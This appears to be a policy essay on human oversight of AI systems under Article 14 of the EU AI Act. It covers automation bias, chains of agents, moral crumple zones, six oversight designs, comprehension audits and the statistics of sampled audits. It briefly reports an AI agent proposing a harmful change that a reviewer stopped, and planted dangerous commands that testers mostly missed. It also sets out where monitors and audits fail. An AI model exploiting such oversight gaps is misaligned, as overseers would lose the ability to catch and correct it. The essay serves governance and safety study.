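The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires a person to be able to override the system, but not to be present. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough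 authority.

Article 14 also requires the company supplying the system to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is a modest requirement, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them caught 60% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. They would catch fewer if the same resemblance misled both. The second check may matter most in policing and border control, but EU or national lawmakers can waive it there if they consider it disproportionate.

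No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Many of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that need an outside safety assessment. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns.

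The list of sensitive uses includes screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes recruitment agents as high-risk but lists only transparency and product-security rules for coding agents. Article 14 will therefore usually not govern who approves a coding agent's commands.

### One system or a chain of them?

Article 14 refers to "the high-risk AI system", in the singular. If one company sells several agents as a single product, regulators could treat the whole group as the system. The article is harder to apply to a chain of agents from different companies, where one firm's agent might shortlist job applicants, another's might check their backgrounds, and a third's might send the rejections.

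If five linked systems each handle 98% of cases correctly, their errors are unrelated, and an error in any of them spoils the result, the whole chain gets only about 90% of cases right (0.98^5). Each overseer watches one system that rarely fails, and nobody is responsible for noticing that the chain gets about one case in ten wrong.

Nannini and colleagues argue that legislators wrote Article 14 with a fairly self-contained system in mind. In a chain of agents that delegate to one another, people never see most of the intermediate results, and nobody has a tested method for judging whether oversight of the whole chain is adequate. As of April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

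Even a single agent can be hard to oversee in the way Article 14 expects. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the article assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. An overseer cannot recall an email an agent has already sent. A company could have a person approve every action first, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that this "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". The reviewer would face the same constant approval requests that led Claude Code's users to stop reading them.

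### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Ohio's grid operators made this error in 2003 after their alarm software failed. Automation bias can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitoring a simulated flight with a mostly reliable computer aid made both kinds of error and did worse than people without the aid.

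Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews research on automation bias and reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Just making overseers aware of it is therefore unlikely to help much. Explaining the output does not reliably help either. In some studies, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations, and in another, people who could see more of how a model worked became worse at noticing its errors.

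Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. But people also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Overseers therefore need to know when to trust the machine, and telling them only to trust it less could make their decisions worse.

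Some evidence is more encouraging. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed. People can evidently catch serious errors, but a rule that relies on them to do so needs evidence that they will do it regularly.

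### How oversight can make a flawed system acceptable

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every result. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful", but none of them defines that word precisely.

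Green argues that these rules can do harm as well as fail to help, because officials and the public may accept a flawed algorithm if they assume a person will correct it. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was concerned about the program's errors and biases, but relied on judges' freedom to override it. If judges are poor at deciding when to override the program, that freedom makes it more acceptable without making it safer.

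Some guidance also warns that an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. This could encourage reviewers to override correct decisions. Suppose an algorithm gets 99 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrides five of the 100 to show independence. At least four of those overrides must be wrong, so the number of errors rises from one to at least four.

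Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. If officials would often have to correct the algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green's evidence is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because an official cannot look up the right answer. People should find it easier to recognise that a command will delete a database, but the testers who saw planted commands refused only 13.6% of them, so people may still fail to stop errors they could recognise. The critique also applies only to people who judge each decision as the algorithm produces it, not to those who set limits in advance or decide whether to use the system.

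### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident. Elish calls this person's role a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

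One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, and the control room's designers had not included a display the operators needed.

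Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects to judging those actions without considering the conditions other people created. She makes the same argument about the pilots of Air France flight 447. Article 14 could put more people in this position if organisations appoint overseers who have a stop button but lack the time or information to know when to press it.

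Another European law may shift some responsibility back to manufacturers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. The directive lets courts presume, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, that a product was defective or caused the harm, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. An injured person would then have less need to blame an operator.

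Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for human control to be more than nominal. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

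Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A power grid relay can meet both if it disconnects lines only when the engineers who set it would want it to and those engineers can answer for the settings. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 failed the tracking condition, even though its crew approved the launch, because the system treated a friendly aircraft as a missile.

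The tracing condition is easy to satisfy badly, since an investigator can nearly always find somebody who clicked "approve". To avoid creating a moral crumple zone, the trace has to lead to a person who understood the system and could have changed the outcome. Companies would need good records to show this. Nannini and colleagues argue that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules requires a record of who exercised authority over individual actions, which the governance software now on sale does not provide.

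### Six designs compared

Managers and engineers can keep people in control without having them watch every action. The table compares six ways to do it.

| Design | Pressure it relieves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the fast component | Capacity gap and response-time gap | Output | Rivals stay fast and take the business |
| Preset limits | Response-time gap | Some useful actions that the limit blocks | Somebody sets the limit wrongly, or harm occurs within it |
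| Timescale separation | Response-time gap | Reserves that stand idle most of the time | The reserve runs out before people act |
| Earlier and fewer decisions | Capacity gap and hand-off cost | Control over the steps in between | The harm comes from a step that the plan left out |
| Sampled audits | Capacity gap | Skilled people's time | The fault is rare, or the checker misses it |
| Practised manual fallback | Response-time gap that grows as skills fade | Regular practice at lower output | The work is too fast or too plentiful for people |

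Slowing the machine is the simplest design because people can keep working as before. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and argues that governments should therefore outlaw large swarms of them. The true limit depends on how often each agent needs attention. A person who spends three minutes on each agent every half hour can follow ten. Checking each agent only every five hours raises the limit to 100, but each agent can then do ten times as much between checks.

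A ban on swarms would also prevent valuable work. Davenport acknowledges that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A trading halt stops every trader at once, but a company that restricts its own agents can't be sure its competitors will do the same.

Preset limits let the machine keep its speed while bounding the damage it can do before a person notices:

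largest loss before a check = permitted loss per hour × hours between checks

If an agent can spend at most $50 an hour and its supervisor checks on it every four hours, it can waste no more than $200 between checks. If the supervisor starts checking only once a day, somebody has to lower the limit to about $8 an hour to keep the maximum loss at $200. Staged rollout similarly limits how many computers a faulty update can reach.

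This calculation covers only the kind of harm somebody thought to limit. An agent that stays within its budget can still send a customer's records to the wrong person.

Timescale separation also gives people time, as it does for grid dispatchers, but it relies on a reserve as well as a limit. An office that automates its invoices could keep a few days' cash in hand so that suppliers still get paid while someone investigates a fault. If the office later runs that reserve down to save money, it will have to respond to faults much faster, and a person may be too slow to do it.

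Having people decide earlier, for example by approving a plan instead of each command, reduces interruptions and lets them consider the purpose of the work. A company can recover some control over the individual steps by requiring the agent to ask again before any irreversible action not in the plan. These requests have to be rare enough that people keep reading them.

A manual fallback needs people who still have the skill and a system that can run at their pace. Automation may weaken the skill or stop people from acquiring it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not much faster on average. Developers who learn this way may be poorly prepared to take over when an AI agent fails.

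Even skilled people cannot process as much work as the machine, so work piles up until it is running again. An office can accept this if the items can wait. Otherwise it must also slow the preceding step, much as air traffic controllers give an aircraft more room when its automatic altitude-keeping fails.

All six designs add expense or reduce output, so a rival could gain an advantage by doing without them. A law that required everyone to use them would make them easier to keep, but Article 14 might not be such a law. Nannini and colleagues consider it an open question whether the article already allows people to oversee agents through audits and general supervision, or whether the EU would first have to amend it.

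### Audits that test whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits of leading AI laboratories to test whether the people responsible for the research understand what they are building. Most audits examine a product or a company's procedures instead.

The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The work could include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. The auditors would study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

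For every important aspect of the work, at least one team member would have to explain the design, what the software does and why the team made its main choices. The team would also need to know its results well. Nobody would have to explain a model's behavior in more depth than the field as a whole understands it.

A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap, or fail. A team that failed would have to stop developing that piece of work, and the company would have to pause any release that depends on it, until the team showed that it understood the work. A part of the company that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal.

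When a team can't read everything its AI agents produce, a common response is to let some of the work through unread. A comprehension audit gives the team a reason to slow the agents or spend more time reading instead, because a team that produces more than it can understand risks having to stop. If Mosier's finding about accountability applies here, the prospect of an audit might make people check more carefully even when the auditors never choose their work.

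A team that understands its design and explains it well might still overlook a few harmful lines in code that nobody read closely. Team members might also study hard just before the meeting, so the auditors would give little notice and look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it.

Bodkin and colleagues, citing Elish, discuss the danger that the audits could also create scapegoats. They propose making the company responsible for correcting a failure and forbidding it to punish individuals. This safeguard is reasonable, but coworkers may still blame the team that held up a release.

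A more serious difficulty with comprehension audits, which test what staff understand, is keeping the auditors independent. Few people have the expertise to examine this work, and auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access have a reason to be lenient. Laboratories might also weaken the audits to keep up with competitors. Bodkin and colleagues think binding outside rules would be the best protection against this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing staff understanding. No laboratory has yet tried a comprehension audit, so there is no direct evidence that the grades would be consistent or that the audits would improve safety.

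### How much a sample can find

An auditor who cannot examine everything can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of items have a fault, the checker notices a fraction d of the faults in front of them, and the sample contains n items. If the faults occur independently, then:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

If 1% of items are faulty, a checker who notices every fault has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. If the checker notices only 13.6% of faults, the share of dangerous commands that the testers refused, the chance falls to 34%.

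| Items checked | Share of faults the checker notices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 95% |
| 300 | 13.6% | 34% |
| 60 | 100% | 45% |
| 2,200 | 13.6% | 95% |

A checker who catches only 13.6% of problems would have to examine about 2,200 items to find as many as a perfect checker would in 300. The perfect checker would find more in 60 items than the first would in 300. It would therefore make sense to check fewer items, even at five times as long per item, if the extra time really made the checker that much better. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for a trained auditor, because the testers were doing other work and did not know to look for planted commands.

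Comprehension audits need much smaller samples if poor understanding is common. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, auditors need 90 for the same chance. These figures assume the auditors never pass a team that should have failed. If they wrongly passed half of those teams, they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing work that looks risky, but they then need a separate random sample to estimate how common the problem is.

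Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread decline but poor at catching a single harmful act. If one action in 10,000 deletes a company's database, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Even if it does, the auditor finds out after the database is gone. To prevent the loss, the company has to deny the agent permission to delete the database or require separate approval first.
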